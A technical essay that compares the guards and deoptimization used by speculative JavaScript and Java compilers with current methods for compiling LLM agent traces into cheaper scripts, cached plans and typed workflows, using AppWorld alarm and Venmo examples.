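# Guarding AI behavior specialized to one request: what speculative compilers can and cannot teach

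## Specialized behavior and the general behavior it replaces

A language-model agent is a program that passes a request to a language model, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the work is done. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured messages that name a function, such as one that reads a calendar, and supply its arguments. This process is flexible but takes a lot of computation, because every step requires another call to the model and every call processes the whole history again. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 14 model calls per request for two of Anthropic's Claude models on a benchmark of 87 tasks.

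Many requests recur with only a new date or file, so developers use a successful run to build something that takes less computation, such as a script or a stored plan, to handle the next similar request. This is called specialization. Compilers for dynamic programming languages have done much the same to ordinary programs since the 1990s, with a safeguard. The fast code checks the conditions it depends on, and when a check fails, execution returns to slower code that handles every case.

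### An alarm and an addition

Suppose a user asks an agent to set the wake-up alarm on a phone 40 minutes earlier and "disable the rest". The agent lists the alarms, picks out the one for waking up, finds it set to 7:30, moves it to 6:50, switches off the others and reports that it has finished. The trace of this run is the record of the request, each tool call with its arguments, and the results.

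Turning the trace into a script means deciding which parts of it to keep. A trace holds reusable procedure along with accidental history such as retries and abandoned exploration, as *TraceCompiler* (2026) points out, and even the useful steps leave a choice open. A very literal script would write 6:50 into alarm number three. A more careful one might look like this, with the user's account supplied from outside:

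```
alarm = find_alarm(label = "Wake up")
set_time(alarm, alarm.time - 40 minutes)
disable_all_except(alarm)
report_done()
```

The script reads the alarm's current time from the phone, so it still works after some changes. But it hard-codes a label, a direction and an amount.

| Later request | What the script does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same words a week later, alarm now at 8:00 | Moves the alarm to 7:20 | Right |
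| The same words from another user with a "Wake up" alarm | Moves that user's alarm | Right |
| The same words from a user whose alarm has the label "Gym" | Finds no alarm and stops | Wrong, with an error |
| 20 minutes earlier | Moves the alarm 40 minutes earlier | Wrong, no error |
| 40 minutes later | Moves the alarm 40 minutes earlier | Wrong by 80 minutes, no error |
| The go-to-sleep alarm, 40 minutes earlier | Moves the wake-up alarm and switches off the go-to-sleep alarm | Wrong, no error |

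If the script had also hard-coded the first user's login, a second user's request would have changed the first user's phone. In each silent case, every tool call succeeds and the script reports that it is done.

The request comes from an experiment in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated versions of the request that varied the alarm, the direction, the amount and the user's data, and had a model write a workflow from recorded runs, or traces. A workflow written from one trace solved four of ten held-out cases. The model had seen only one label and one direction, and it wrote them into the workflow as fixed values because nothing in a single trace shows that they vary. Three traces were enough to solve all ten cases. For another task, following the artists of some genre on Spotify,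 one trace was enough for ten out of ten. The perfect scores are better evidence that the workflows handle new phones than that they handle new requests, since the researchers made sure that every wording in the test also occurred somewhere in their pool of traces.

The savings are large enough to explain why people compile workflows. The alarm workflow compiled from all the traces cost $0.000034 and took 0.6 seconds per run, while the agent cost $0.001573 and took 38 seconds.

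A much smaller example is the expression `a + b` in JavaScript. An interpreter executes a program directly and has to work out what each operation means every time it reaches it. For `+`, this takes a lot of work. WebKit's *Speculation in JavaScriptCore*, which describes the browser project's JavaScript engine, lists what the operation may do: add two 32-bit integers, add two floating-point numbers, join two strings, or call methods that the programmer wrote, which may do anything. A just-in-time compiler translates parts of a program into machine code while the program is running, so it can use what has happened so far. If only integers have ever reached this particular `+`, the compiler emits code for integer addition alone, behind a check that `a` and `b` are integers. If a string turns up later, the engine deoptimizes. *Speculative Optimizations for WebAssembly using Deopts and Inlining*,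 from the team behind Chrome's V8 engine, describes this as throwing the optimized code away and continuing in the unoptimized code.

*Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) cites a short loop that shifts the elements of an array. One pass through the loop takes 210 machine instructions in general code and 13 when the compiler can assume integers.

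"Only integers so far" and "only *earlier* so far" are the same kind of evidence, and neither guarantees what the next case will be. But the compiler emits the integer check with the integer code because it introduced the assumption and has a record of it. Whoever wrote `- 40 minutes` into the script may never have noticed making an assumption.

### Valid domains and guards

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let *r* be a request and *s* the state in which it arrives: everything outside the request that bears on the result, such as the alarms on the phone or, for the addition, the values of `a` and `b`. The general behavior *G* is what the system does when it works the request out afresh, including both the answer it returns and the changes it makes. The specialized behavior *S* is the cheaper replacement. The valid domain *D* is the set of pairs (*r*, *s*) for which *S* is acceptable.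 A guard *g* is a test that returns 1 or 0 for each pair, and the system as a whole then follows a simple rule:

- if *g*(*r*, *s*) = 1, run *S*;
- if *g*(*r*, *s*) = 0, run *G*.

A guard is sound if *g*(*r*, *s*) = 1 implies that (*r*, *s*) is in *D*. With a sound guard, the combined system does acceptable work wherever *G* does, whatever mistakes *S* would make on its own.

Even for addition, it is easy to write an unsound guard. Integer-only code for `a + b` is correct only if both inputs are integers and their sum fits into 32 bits. A guard that tests only the types of `a` and `b` would pass 2,147,483,647 + 1, and plain 32-bit arithmetic would wrap the result around to −2,147,483,648. This is why WebKit's compiler can speculate that the result won't overflow, as well as speculating about the input types.

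For the alarm script, a guard that checks only for the words "alarm" and "40 minutes" is unsound, because it passes a request to move the alarm 40 minutes later. A guard that requires the original sentence word for word, and exactly one alarm labelled "Wake up" on the phone, is much closer to sound. But it is sound only while the alarm app works as it did during the recorded run. If an update changes what "disable" does, the app's version belongs in *s*, and a guard that doesn't check the version can pass a request that now lies outside *D*.

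Acceptable behavior is harder to define for agents than for compilers. Flückiger and colleagues require that all versions of a function be observationally equivalent, so that no program can tell from the results which version ran. *D* is then the set of states in which *S* and *G* agree, and *G* is right by definition. For an agent, *G* can be wrong. The agent whose traces García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled solved nine of the ten alarm cases, while the workflow made from those traces solved all ten. In the case it failed, the agent moved the right alarm to the right time but then returned "22:30" where the task called for no answer. An agent's behavior also varies between runs, so *S* has no single fixed behavior to match. In *FlashScript*, Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) repeated the same data-analysis tasks with an unaided agent, and only 82% of the repeat runs ended in the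 same state as the first.

Sometimes a request is too ambiguous to determine whether a specialized script is inside its valid domain. *A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) proposes software that specializes itself to its users as a just-in-time compiler specializes machine code. In one of its examples, a spreadsheet user asks for the rows where a submission has not arrived by August 24. The request doesn't specify whether the 24th counts or which time zone applies. Until somebody decides, there is no fact about whether a script that excludes the 24th is inside its valid domain. Most office requests, unlike JavaScript's `+`, have no written definition to consult.

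A guard can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets *S* run outside *D*, and a false alarm stops *S* when it would have done acceptable work. A sound guard has no false passes, but it may raise any number of false alarms. For example, a guard that always returns 0 is sound, but it never lets *S* run. A guard that always returns 1 never raises a false alarm, but it provides no protection.

These errors differ greatly in cost. By the figures above, a false alarm on the alarm task wastes about $0.0015 and 37 seconds, the difference between running the agent and running the workflow. A false pass may mean that somebody oversleeps. If that harm is valued at $10, one false pass costs as much as about 6,500 false alarms. Then, assuming the agent itself is reliable, money alone would justify running the script only when its chance of being wrong is below roughly one in 6,500. The ratio shrinks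 when a mistake is harmless or easy to undo, or when the user cannot wait 38 seconds, so no single level of strictness is right for every guard.

The errors also differ in whether the system can learn from them. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a system for routine work such as sorting support tickets. When its guard refuses an input, the original agent handles it, and the system stores the agent's answer for use in later rebuilding its compiled program. A false alarm therefore adds a new example. After a false pass, the agent never runs, so there is no second answer to compare with the first, and the mistake can recur indefinitely. With a loosely set guard, 48.9% of the compiled program's answers had the wrong label, and nothing in the running system signalled it.

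### Answers, plans, programs and computations

So far *S* has been a script, but systems specialize at several levels, and *D* looks different at each.

The simplest thing to keep is the final answer. A semantic cache stores requests with their responses and returns an old response when a similar request comes in. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumes the output depends only on the prompt, whereas an agent's output often depends on outside data. For example, the same request to summarize a dataset needs a different summary for each dataset. In the alarm example, the user reads that the alarm is now set for 6:50, but no alarm has moved, because the cache repeats the message without performing the action it describes.

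Zhang and colleagues keep the plan instead. Their system strips names and numbers out of a completed run, files the remaining template under a keyword, and has a small, cheap model fit the template to the next request with the same keyword. This cut costs by about half on average across their workloads, while accuracy stayed at 96.6% of what a large model achieved by planning every time. An alarm template would list the steps: find the alarm the user means, compute the new time, set it and disable the others. The small model might then act on the word "later" in a new request. *D* is wider than for the script, but its boundary is unclear because the small model can adapt the plan badly.

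A program fixes more than a plan does. Sabouri and colleagues describe a range of programs. At one end, a program with no model calls behaves consistently but is limited to the inputs it came from. At the other, a program made entirely of model calls is the same as the agent loop. The alarm workflow compiled from all the traces is close to the first end, with ordinary code for 14 of its 16 steps. In the other two, a model answers closed questions about the type of alarm and the direction, the values that the one-trace version had frozen.

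Finally, a system can specialize the computation inside the model. The method in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) selects which part of the network to use for each input, activating 3 billion parameters of a larger model. Test-time training goes further by changing some of the parameters. The system in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adjusts a small set of weights while reading the prompt, before it answers. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a second network that generates candidate weight changes from the current query alone.

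These methods normally use the specialization only on the input it came from, so the question of whether it fits hardly arises. It becomes a hard question when someone keeps the altered weights for the next request, because a weight update has no readable line like the `- 40 minutes` in a script. One common form of reuse inside the model does have a reliable guard. Serving systems store the intermediate values that a model computed for a stretch of text and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Those values depend only on the text and the model, so comparing both is enough to establish that they still apply. The guard is sound because *S* depends on so little, but for the same reason the system avoids only rereading that text, and the model still has to work out what to do.

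For any such system, we can ask which properties of *G* besides correctness *S* can lose, and whether guards, together with a way back to *G*, can catch the loss before it does harm. Research on agents has gone further in building *S* than in building *g*. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave for future work the component that would decide whether a compiled workflow or the agent should handle a new request. Ni and colleagues gave each task its own stored program, so their savings do not account for the cost of choosing a program or for errors in that choice.

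## How speculative compilers check and abandon specialized code

Compiler engineers have worked for decades on guards and on how to return to general code when a guard fails. One small function can illustrate both.

### From integers to a string

```
function total(a, b) {
  let fee = 32;
  let sum = a + b;
  return sum + fee;
}
```

The engine first translates the function into bytecode, a compact list of instructions that its interpreter can execute directly. In simplified form, with a number for each position:

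```
0   fee = 32
1   sum = a + b
2   result = sum + fee
3   return result
```

Suppose the program keeps calling `total` with integers, as in `total(2, 3)` and `total(10, 4)`. The interpreter runs the general `+` each time and records information about the operation. In JavaScriptCore, as WebKit explains, this includes the argument types and whether an integer addition has ever exceeded 32 bits. The engine also keeps a score for each function, adding 15 points for each call and 1 for each turn of a loop. At 500 points, the function moves to a simple compiler that continues to record types. After another 1,000 points, it moves to the first compiler that speculates in the way shown here. The engine adjusts these thresholds for the function's size and other factors.

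That compiler assumes that the arguments will still be integers, and produces something like this:

```
guard: a is an integer    else go to 1 with a = a, b = b, fee = 32
guard: b is an integer    else go to 1 with a = a, b = b, fee = 32
sum = a + b               (32-bit addition)
guard: no overflow        else go to 1 with a = a, b = b, fee = 32
result = sum + 32         (32-bit addition)
guard: no overflow        else go to 2 with sum = sum, fee = 32
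return result
```

Each `else` is followed by a position in the bytecode and a state map, which gives a value for every variable the interpreter will need from that position on. The fast code has no variable `fee`, because the compiler wrote 32 directly into the addition, so the map supplies the constant. The last map leaves out `a` and `b`, because nothing from position 2 onwards reads them.

Now the program calls `total("2", 3)`. The guard on `a` fails, so the engine uses the map to build the interpreter's frame, the block of memory that holds a function's variables.

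| The interpreter needs | Where the engine finds it | Restored value |
|---|---|---|
| Its position | Stored with the failed guard | 1 |
| `a` | The fast code's copy of the argument | `"2"` |
| `b` | The fast code's copy of the argument | 3 |
| `fee` | A constant in the state map | 32 |

The interpreter carries on from position 1. It joins `"2"` and 3 into `"23"`, joins that with 32, and returns `"2332"`, exactly as if the fast code had never existed. The engine has also now seen a string at this `+`, so a later compilation can avoid assuming integers. (When repeated failures should make it discard the fast code is a separate decision.)

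The fast code could instead call the general addition for this one operation and then continue. JavaScriptCore does this where its records give it little confidence. But in a function that computes `x + 42` and later `x + 100`, fast code that can continue after finding a string in `x` has to check `x` again at the later addition. If execution always leaves the fast code for good after a failed check, any `x` that reaches the later addition there has already passed, so the compiler can omit the second check. Much of the speed comes from omitting checks in this way.

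### Caches, versions and watched facts

Reading a property, as in `o.f`, also has a slow general form. A JavaScript object behaves like a table from names to values, and a program can add or delete entries at any time, so in principle every read needs a lookup. In practice, the objects that reach a given line of code usually have the same properties in the same order. Engines therefore store the list of properties separately, in what WebKit's engineers call a structure, and similar objects share one. An inline cache stores, at the place where the read happens, the structure that turned up before and the slot where it keeps `f`:

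```
if o.structure == 42:
    v = o.slots[0]
else:
    v = general lookup of "f", which may update the cache
```

The guard compares two numbers. After a miss, the engine does one slow lookup and continues running the surrounding code, so it has no state to reconstruct. An inline cache can also hold several structures, and it records what has happened at that line. If the caches for a read all contain the same single structure, the speculating compilers replace them with a guard that deoptimizes on a miss.

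The inputs a function receives often depend on where it is called. In an example from WebKit, a function `foo` reads `o.f` from objects with three different structures, but one of its callers, `bar`, always passes objects with the same structure. The compiler inlines `foo` by copying its body into `bar`, and gives the copy its own cache. A later compilation of `bar` can then specialize the copy to one structure, while `foo` itself still handles all three. The program doesn't need to choose between the versions at run time, because the location of the call determines which one runs.

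Flückiger and colleagues generalize this by letting a function have any number of versions, each with its own assumptions. Suppose an engine adds assumptions A, B and C in that order, and B then fails. Going back through the versions leads to the one that assumes only A, which loses the benefit of C even though C still holds. They suggest continuing in a version that assumes A and C. In 2018 they knew of no engine that did this.

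Switching versions in the middle of a call is called on-stack replacement, because the engine replaces the function's frame on the program's stack. Deoptimization switches from fast code to general code, and engines also switch in the opposite direction. A program may call a function only once but run its loop ten million times, so if the engine waited for the next call to use the fast code, that code would never run. JavaScriptCore therefore enters the new code at the top of the loop. Entry is harder to support than exit, because wherever execution can enter from outside, the compiler can no longer rely on what earlier code established, so JavaScriptCore allows entry only where the benefit is high.

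Some assumptions concern facts that hardly ever change. In `Math.pow(42, 2)`, the program might have replaced `Math` or its `pow` property with something else, but checking both on every run would waste time. JavaScriptCore sets watchpoints on them and compiles the call as if the function were a constant. If anything overwrites either property, the watchpoint fires and the engine discards the code that depended on it. Java engines do the same with the assumption that no subclass overrides a certain method, and test it whenever the program loads a new class. If the affected code is running when an assumption fails, the engine also has to move that run to general code. Watching moves the work of checking from the code that relies on a fact to the code that might change it, and it works only if the engine detects every operation that could change the fact.

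A compiler can leave a check to the hardware. *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (2026) describes how HotSpot, a Java engine, drops its explicit tests for null pointers. If the program then dereferences a null pointer, the operating system sends a signal, and HotSpot's handler deoptimizes the code.

Most of these techniques are older than JavaScript. Deutsch and Schiffman introduced inline caches for Smalltalk in 1984, and Chambers, Ungar and Lee developed shared object structures for Self, a research language, in 1989. Deoptimization also comes from Self, where it was meant for debugging, according to Flückiger and colleagues. Self's compiler inlined functions aggressively, but its designers wanted programmers to be able to step through the source as written, so the system rebuilt unoptimized frames when someone needed to inspect them. HotSpot later used the same technique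 to back out of assumptions about a program's classes, and engines for JavaScript, Ruby and R followed.

### Effects that must not happen twice

In `total`, the interpreter can safely redo the addition at position 1, because an integer addition changes nothing outside the function. But if the function printed a receipt, and a guard after the printing resumed at a position before it, the receipt would print twice when the guard failed. Flückiger and colleagues therefore forbid a compiler to move an instruction with a side effect ahead of a guard whose failure would repeat that instruction. The fast code may do only work that can't be observed from outside between the point where general code would resume and the guard, so redoing that work only takes extra time. They liken the resumption point to the start of a transaction, and a compiler that must be able to deoptimize anywhere needs a new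 resumption point after every side effect.

Effects are harder to handle in a system that cannot resume in the middle of a computation. *Iridescent* (Anand, Garg and Kaufmann, 2025) describes a framework that specializes programs in languages such as C++ and Rust while they are serving requests. Developers mark values that might be worth fixing as constants, and the framework compiles versions with different choices, runs each for a while and keeps the one that performs best overall. In the paper's running example, a server that multiplies matrices block by block, fixing the block size at compile time raised throughput by up to 6.5 times. The best size for 64-by-64 matrices was 32 on one processor and 2 on another, so no developer could have picked it in advance.

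Iridescent inserts guards by default and keeps the original version of each specialized function. When a guard fails, the specialized function throws an exception, and a small piece of intermediate code catches it and runs the original function from the beginning. We call this fallback, not deoptimization. Rerunning the function would repeat anything the specialized version had already done, so the developer supplies a cleanup function to undo it. Anand and colleagues call this cleanup best-effort and acknowledge that some effects, such as sending a packet to another machine, cannot be undone. Their claim that guards keep the system correct throughout the search therefore holds only if every guard runs before any effect that cleanup cannot reverse.

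### What the proofs cover

An engine that deoptimizes has two versions of every optimized function and many places to cross between them, and a mistake in any state map can corrupt a result. Flückiger and colleagues made this manageable by writing assumptions into the program itself. They designed sourir, a small language like those compilers use internally, with an instruction called `assume`. The instruction contains the condition to test, the position to go to if the test fails, and the state map, much like the guard lines in the listing for `total`. A compiler pass that changes a variable can then find the state maps that use it and update them too.

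Their proofs rely on the observational equivalence of all versions and on a second property they call assumption transparency, which means that deoptimizing would give the right result even when the assumption holds. Equivalence alone is not enough. Suppose a function prints its argument `x`, and one version of it has an `assume` whose condition is always true and whose state map sets `x` to 42. This version behaves correctly because it never deoptimizes, but adding another condition to the `assume` could make the program print 42. When transparency holds, a compiler can add conditions freely, because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary exit, which changes the running time but not the result.

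They use these properties to prove that several standard optimizations preserve a program's behavior: replacing variables with known constants, deleting code that can no longer run, and inlining. They prove the same for three transformations of the guards, such as moving a check out of a loop. To do this, they pair each state of the original program with a state of the optimized one, and show that if either program can read or print something next, the other can do the same, and the two end in another paired state.

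The theorems cover a fixed set of versions at one moment, not an engine that creates versions as it runs. They leave out the translation to machine code and the mechanism that monitors facts and invalidates code. Sourir is a model for reasoning, not part of a working engine, although V8's developers confirmed to Flückiger and colleagues that the arguments carry over to V8.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, November 2026) presents a small JavaScript engine with type guards, inline caches, deoptimization and on-stack replacement, along with a proof about the complete engine's executable files for two kinds of processor. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and the proof in four weeks. The engine is 6,500 lines of C, and the proof is about 485,000 lines. The theorem states that, whatever program, options and files the engine receives, it always either exits or can execute its next instruction.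 For example, it never accesses memory that the operating system has not given it and never runs code that it has not made executable. The theorem covers all the machine code the engine could generate from any record of observed types.

The proof assumes that the formal models of the processors and the model of how Linux runs a process are accurate, and that the Lean proof checker is correct. Because the proof is about the C compiler's output, it doesn't need to assume that the compiler is correct. For one of the two processors, it also assumes that a script correctly extracts the code from the executable.

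The theorem guarantees safety but not correct results, and that omission matters more than the guarantee for the comparison with agents. Ebner notes that the proof shows only that the interpreter can safely continue after deoptimization. An engine that swapped `a` and `b` when restoring them, or one that never finished, would still satisfy the theorem. The language lacks closures and exceptions, and the compiler is simple and lacks the heavier optimizations in which most production bugs occur. The closest work on correctness that Ebner cites is CoreJIT, a compiler with a proof that speculation preserves a program's meaning down to assembly language. That proof assumes that the last step to installed code and the routines that support it are correct.

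SafeJIT also had two bugs that a complete proof initially missed. On some processors, an engine must flush a cache after writing new machine code, or the processor may execute old instructions. The engine ignored the possibility that the flush would fail, and the proof still succeeded because the model of the computer had no such cache. An agent based on a different AI model found the problem when the researcher asked it to look for unrealistic premises. After the cache was added to the model, the proof failed, which exposed the faulty code. The other bug also came from an overly optimistic premise, this time about memory addresses.

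### When speculation pays

Correct deoptimization can still make a program slower. WebKit treats each speculation as a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption holds on a given run, *B* the time saved when it does, and *C* the time lost when it doesn't. The bet pays on average if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

For *B*, WebKit uses the whole difference in running time between an average bytecode instruction in its simplest compiler and in its best one, about 1.48 nanoseconds. This is a generous estimate, since no single assumption accounts for all of it. *C* includes the exit, the slower execution of the rest of the function and a share of the eventual recompilation. To measure it, WebKit modified the engine to deoptimize at random and compared the extra running time with the number of extra exits. Of its two speculating compilers, the one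 that compiles faster had a *C* of 2,499 nanoseconds, and the one that optimizes more had a *C* of 9,998.

The break-even probability is therefore above 0.9994 in the lower-overhead case, or about one failure in 1,700 runs. In the higher-overhead case, it is about one failure in 6,800 runs. This changed how JavaScriptCore gathers evidence. Its developers at first allowed speculation if an assumption held in most cases. They then switched to a fixed limit of 100 counterexamples, lowered it to 20 or 10, and finally found that the best limit was one. Most of the engine's records now show only whether a counterexample has ever occurred, not how often.

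Other systems have very different thresholds, because the threshold depends on how much time a failed guard loses relative to how much a successful one saves. Anand and colleagues mention a policy that would specialize the matrix server to one matrix size if at least 70% of requests had that size. At a 70% success rate, specialization breaks even when a failed guard loses about 2.3 times as much time as a successful one saves, which is plausible when each success speeds up an entire matrix multiplication.

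The alarm script in the previous section had a similar-looking limit of one error in 6,500, but an error there makes somebody oversleep. In WebKit's calculation, a guard catches every failure, and the program loses a few millionths of a second. The formula covers only speculation with sound guards. If a guard misses some failures, the formula must also include the resulting losses, which may be far larger than *C*.

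### When a guard is missing

Guards take time to run, so compilers try to remove as many as they can. Once SafeJIT's compiled code has checked that `i` is an integer for the comparison `i < n`, it doesn't check again for the `i + 1` that follows. Removing the second check is safe only if nothing between the two operations could make `i` a non-integer, so the compiler has to analyze all the code between them.

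Suppose the fast code checks an object's structure, calls another function, and then reads the object's first slot. If the called function can change the object, the earlier check no longer guarantees what is in that slot, so the code must check again after the call. A compiler whose analysis misses this possibility will delete the second check as redundant. If the function does change the object, the program then reads the slot under a false assumption. This is a false pass, in which the engine keeps running the fast code because no guard remains to fail and trigger deoptimization.

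The damage from mistaking a value's type depends on how the code uses the value. In SafeJIT, treating another value as an integer produces a meaningless number but cannot corrupt memory, so the safety proof doesn't need to track integer types. Treating another value as an array is worse because the fast code uses the supposed array's length and location without checking them, and may read or write where it shouldn't. An attacker who controls the program can sometimes use such an error to take over part of the browser. Ebner cites a flaw of this general kind in Chrome, caused by a missing deoptimization, that attackers exploited in 2021. In a 2019 JavaScriptCore flaw, the optimizer had moved an array access ahead of its check.

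Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 241 serious, well-documented vulnerabilities in four JavaScript engines from 2017 to 2024 in *When Flaws Cascade*. They attributed 31.5% to incorrect handling of types, 29.5% to incorrect handling of data structures and 18.7% to errors in optimization algorithms. Wrongly removed guards can fall under more than one of these categories, and each category also includes other mistakes, so the figures show where engines are fragile but not what share of the flaws came from wrongly removed guards. About 27% of the flaws caused wrong behavior without a crash, which makes them harder to notice.

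*Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 3, 2026, Google patched a V8 flaw that attackers were already using, the sixth such flaw in Chrome that year. Five days later, Google fixed another V8 flaw, which let code write outside its proper memory (The News International, *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users*, 2026). A missing guard is only one of many possible causes of such a write. For people at particular risk, Apple and Microsoft offer browser modes that turn off the just-in-time compiler for most or all sites. This gives up the specialized code altogether, and heavy computations can take ten times as long or more.

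### What the design depends on

Speculative compilation can work as well as it does because five conditions hold:

1. The general behavior has a definition. JavaScript's written standard settles what `"2" + 3` means, so a disagreement between fast and general code is a bug in one of them. The definition doesn't enforce itself. JavaScriptCore implements many operations separately in several of its four execution levels, and WebKit concedes that only convention and extensive testing keep them in agreement.

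2. The compiler can enumerate its assumptions. It introduces each one deliberately, at a known instruction, and can attach a guard or a watchpoint there. JavaScriptCore labels every exit with one of 26 kinds, such as an array index out of bounds.

3. The checks are cheap and exact. Comparing an object's structure with a stored number takes one quick operation and leaves no doubt about the answer. Where a direct check would be slow, as with the assumption that a long array has not changed, the engine can watch for writes to the array instead.

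4. The engine can reconstruct the state. Fast and general code come from the same bytecode, so position 1 and the variable `fee` mean the same thing to both. This has a price: the fast code must keep every value that a state map needs and cannot recompute, even if it has no further use for that value itself.

5. No irreversible effect happens twice or goes missing. Repetition is the danger when general code resumes too early. Loss is the danger when the optimizer deletes a write because the fast code never reads the result, although the general code would read it after an exit. Flückiger and colleagues allow the deletion only if the engine can replay the write when it deoptimizes.

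## How AI systems turn a completed request into reusable code

A just-in-time compiler starts from source code that specifies which value feeds which operation, so it only has to predict what kinds of values will occur. An agent leaves only traces, so anyone who wants to reuse its work has to infer from a few runs what must happen every time.

The pipeline in *TraceCompiler* groups traces of the same task, removes calls that contributed nothing, finds which calls depend on which others, works out where each argument should come from, writes a program, and chooses which later requests to send to it. A language model does most of the analysis by following a written procedure. The main example uses traces from AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps for testing agents and is also the source of the alarm task. In three of these traces, an agent asks someone for money through the payment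 app Venmo.

### Separating procedure from accident

To group traces, the system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and puts conversations with similar lists together. It favors splitting one task into two groups over merging two tasks into one, because a split task still yields two valid programs, while a mixed group spoils every later step. The evidence for this stage is weak. On 720 travel-planning dialogues, the system left half ungrouped, and 93% of the rest matched the main subject of their group. When the developers reran the grouping on the data they had released, the closest result had 12 groups instead of 50, and the share of dialogues that matched fell to 55%.

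The agent made 34 calls in the three Venmo traces. About half of them only looked up how the apps' functions work, and a program that already knows this can skip them. Repeated calls are harder to judge, because some repetition is waste and some is the task itself. The system decides by comparing arguments:

- If the arguments change until a call finally succeeds, the earlier calls were failed attempts, and only the last one stays.
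- If each call searches for a different song, every call is necessary.
- If only a page number goes up, the calls form a loop.

In the median of 56 recurring AppWorld tasks, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up 51.4% of the calls. But some exact repeats are useful, such as when an agent rereads a list to confirm that a change worked.

The system next determines which calls depend on earlier ones. One call may follow another because it needs something from the earlier call, or only because the agent happened to make them in that order. Suppose a call *b* has an argument with the value *v*. The system accepts that *b* depends on an earlier call *a* only if *v* fits what *a* returns and could not have come from the user's own words, background information in the prompt, a default value or the result of any other call before *b*. If another origin remains possible, the system marks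 the dependency as suspected and doesn't use it to constrain the order of the program.

Many logs record the arguments of a call but not its result, so the dependencies between calls have to be inferred. In the Venmo traces, the money request uses an access token that only the Venmo login could have supplied, so that dependency is certain. One trace also uses a password that the agent had read nine calls earlier. A rule that links neighboring calls would have wrongly traced the password to a documentation lookup in between. The recipient's email address probably came from a contact search, but that dependency is only suspected, because the logs don't include the user's request, which might have contained the address.

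The developers tested the rule on T1, a set of travel-planning dialogues whose correct plans exist as code, so the 15,775 true dependencies are known. A simple program based on the rule found 94.3% of the true dependencies (recall), and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real (precision). Linking every pair of consecutive calls gave a precision of only 58.4%.

These figures provide little evidence about the idea of ruling out other origins. The program could exclude an earlier call only if that call already had the value among its arguments, since a call that uses a value can't have produced it. On average, this left 8.2 candidates, and the program picked the most recent. When the developers had it pick at random from the same candidates, precision fell to 0.403. So the accuracy came mostly from choosing the latest call, as the paper concludes. A language model applying the full rule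 got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but this was a single run, and the developers did not release its individual answers. A further test on AppWorld reached a precision of 0.993, but it covered only login tokens, and its answer key relied on much the same assumption as the rule.

### What the program may decide for itself

Each argument in the new program needs a source, which can be a constant, an input from the user, a value copied or computed from an earlier result, or a choice left to a language model. A value that stayed the same throughout a trace may not be a constant. A login token, for example, expires, so the program has to get a new one for each session.

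If the user is already logged in, the compiled Venmo workflow needs 11 calls for the three requests that took the agent 34. In two traces, the agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. The traces don't show what should determine where to look, so the compiler leaves that choice to a model.

To test the workflow on requests it had not seen, the developers held out each of the three in turn and allowed only the kinds of search that appeared in the other two. AppWorld checks the final state of the apps with seven tests per request. The workflow passed all seven on two of the requests. The third needed the phone's contacts, which neither of the other traces had used, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money and passed one test. In total it passed 15 of 21 tests, and all six failures were due to unfinished work, not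 to asking the wrong person for money. In the terms used earlier, the guard worked correctly because it stopped the workflow on a request outside the valid domain.

The score somewhat overstates the compiler's ability. The developers had no software to run the compiled workflows, so they translated this one into calls by hand, and they also wrote the rules that extract the details from each request. Running the workflow did correct one of their mistakes. They had concluded from the traces that both kinds of search were necessary, but a trace records only the path the agent took, and searching the phone's contacts would have worked for all three requests.

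For another task, which uses songs from a to-do list to update a Spotify playlist, the compiler produced no program. In all three traces, the agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, and the logs didn't show which one it then did. The paper treats both changes as irreversible. Its rules also forbid leaving such a choice to a model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have less evidence than the compiler had.

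That argument is doubtful here. A new request would probably say whether to add or remove the songs, but the logs didn't include the users' requests. The logs also used a single name for viewing, adding and removing, so at least part of the ambiguity came from the logs rather than the task. Refusing was still the right response to the available evidence. But we don't know how often the compiler would refuse, because the developers tried only two of the 56 recurring tasks.

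Choosing when to run the workflow is the least developed stage. The design compares a new request with earlier ones and runs the workflow only if the similarity exceeds a cautious threshold. Otherwise, the agent handles the request. *TraceCompiler* does not report how well this works, although a wrong match could result in a money request. It also does not report the resources needed for compiling and offers no way to withdraw a workflow when an app changes. The compiler removes the documentation lookups that would have let the agent notice many such changes.

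### Workflows with three kinds of step

García-Carrasco and colleagues rely less on reasoning about the traces and more on running the generated workflow. Their compiler is an agent that reads the traces, writes a workflow, runs it in a copy of AppWorld containing only the traced cases, compares the resulting changes with those in the traces, and fixes the workflow where they differ.

The workflow consists of three kinds of step, defined by what each may produce:

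- EXECUTE runs ordinary code, such as a calculation or a call to an app.
- DECIDE asks a model a question with a fixed form of answer, usually a choice from a list.
- GENERATE asks a model for open-ended output, such as a written explanation.

In simplified form, the alarm workflow looks like this:

```
EXECUTE   alarms = list_alarms()
DECIDE    kind = "wake-up" or "go-to-sleep"
DECIDE    direction = "earlier" or "later"
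EXECUTE   minutes = amount found in the request
EXECUTE   set the chosen alarm, disable the others
EXECUTE   report_done()
```

If the model answers a DECIDE step with something that isn't on the list, the workflow stops with an error. Like a type check in a compiler, this doesn't catch a wrong answer that is still a valid option. If the request is for "later" and the model answers "earlier", the workflow carries on because "earlier" is on the list. A GENERATE step has even less protection because the engine can check only the format of its output, so free text never determines which step comes next.

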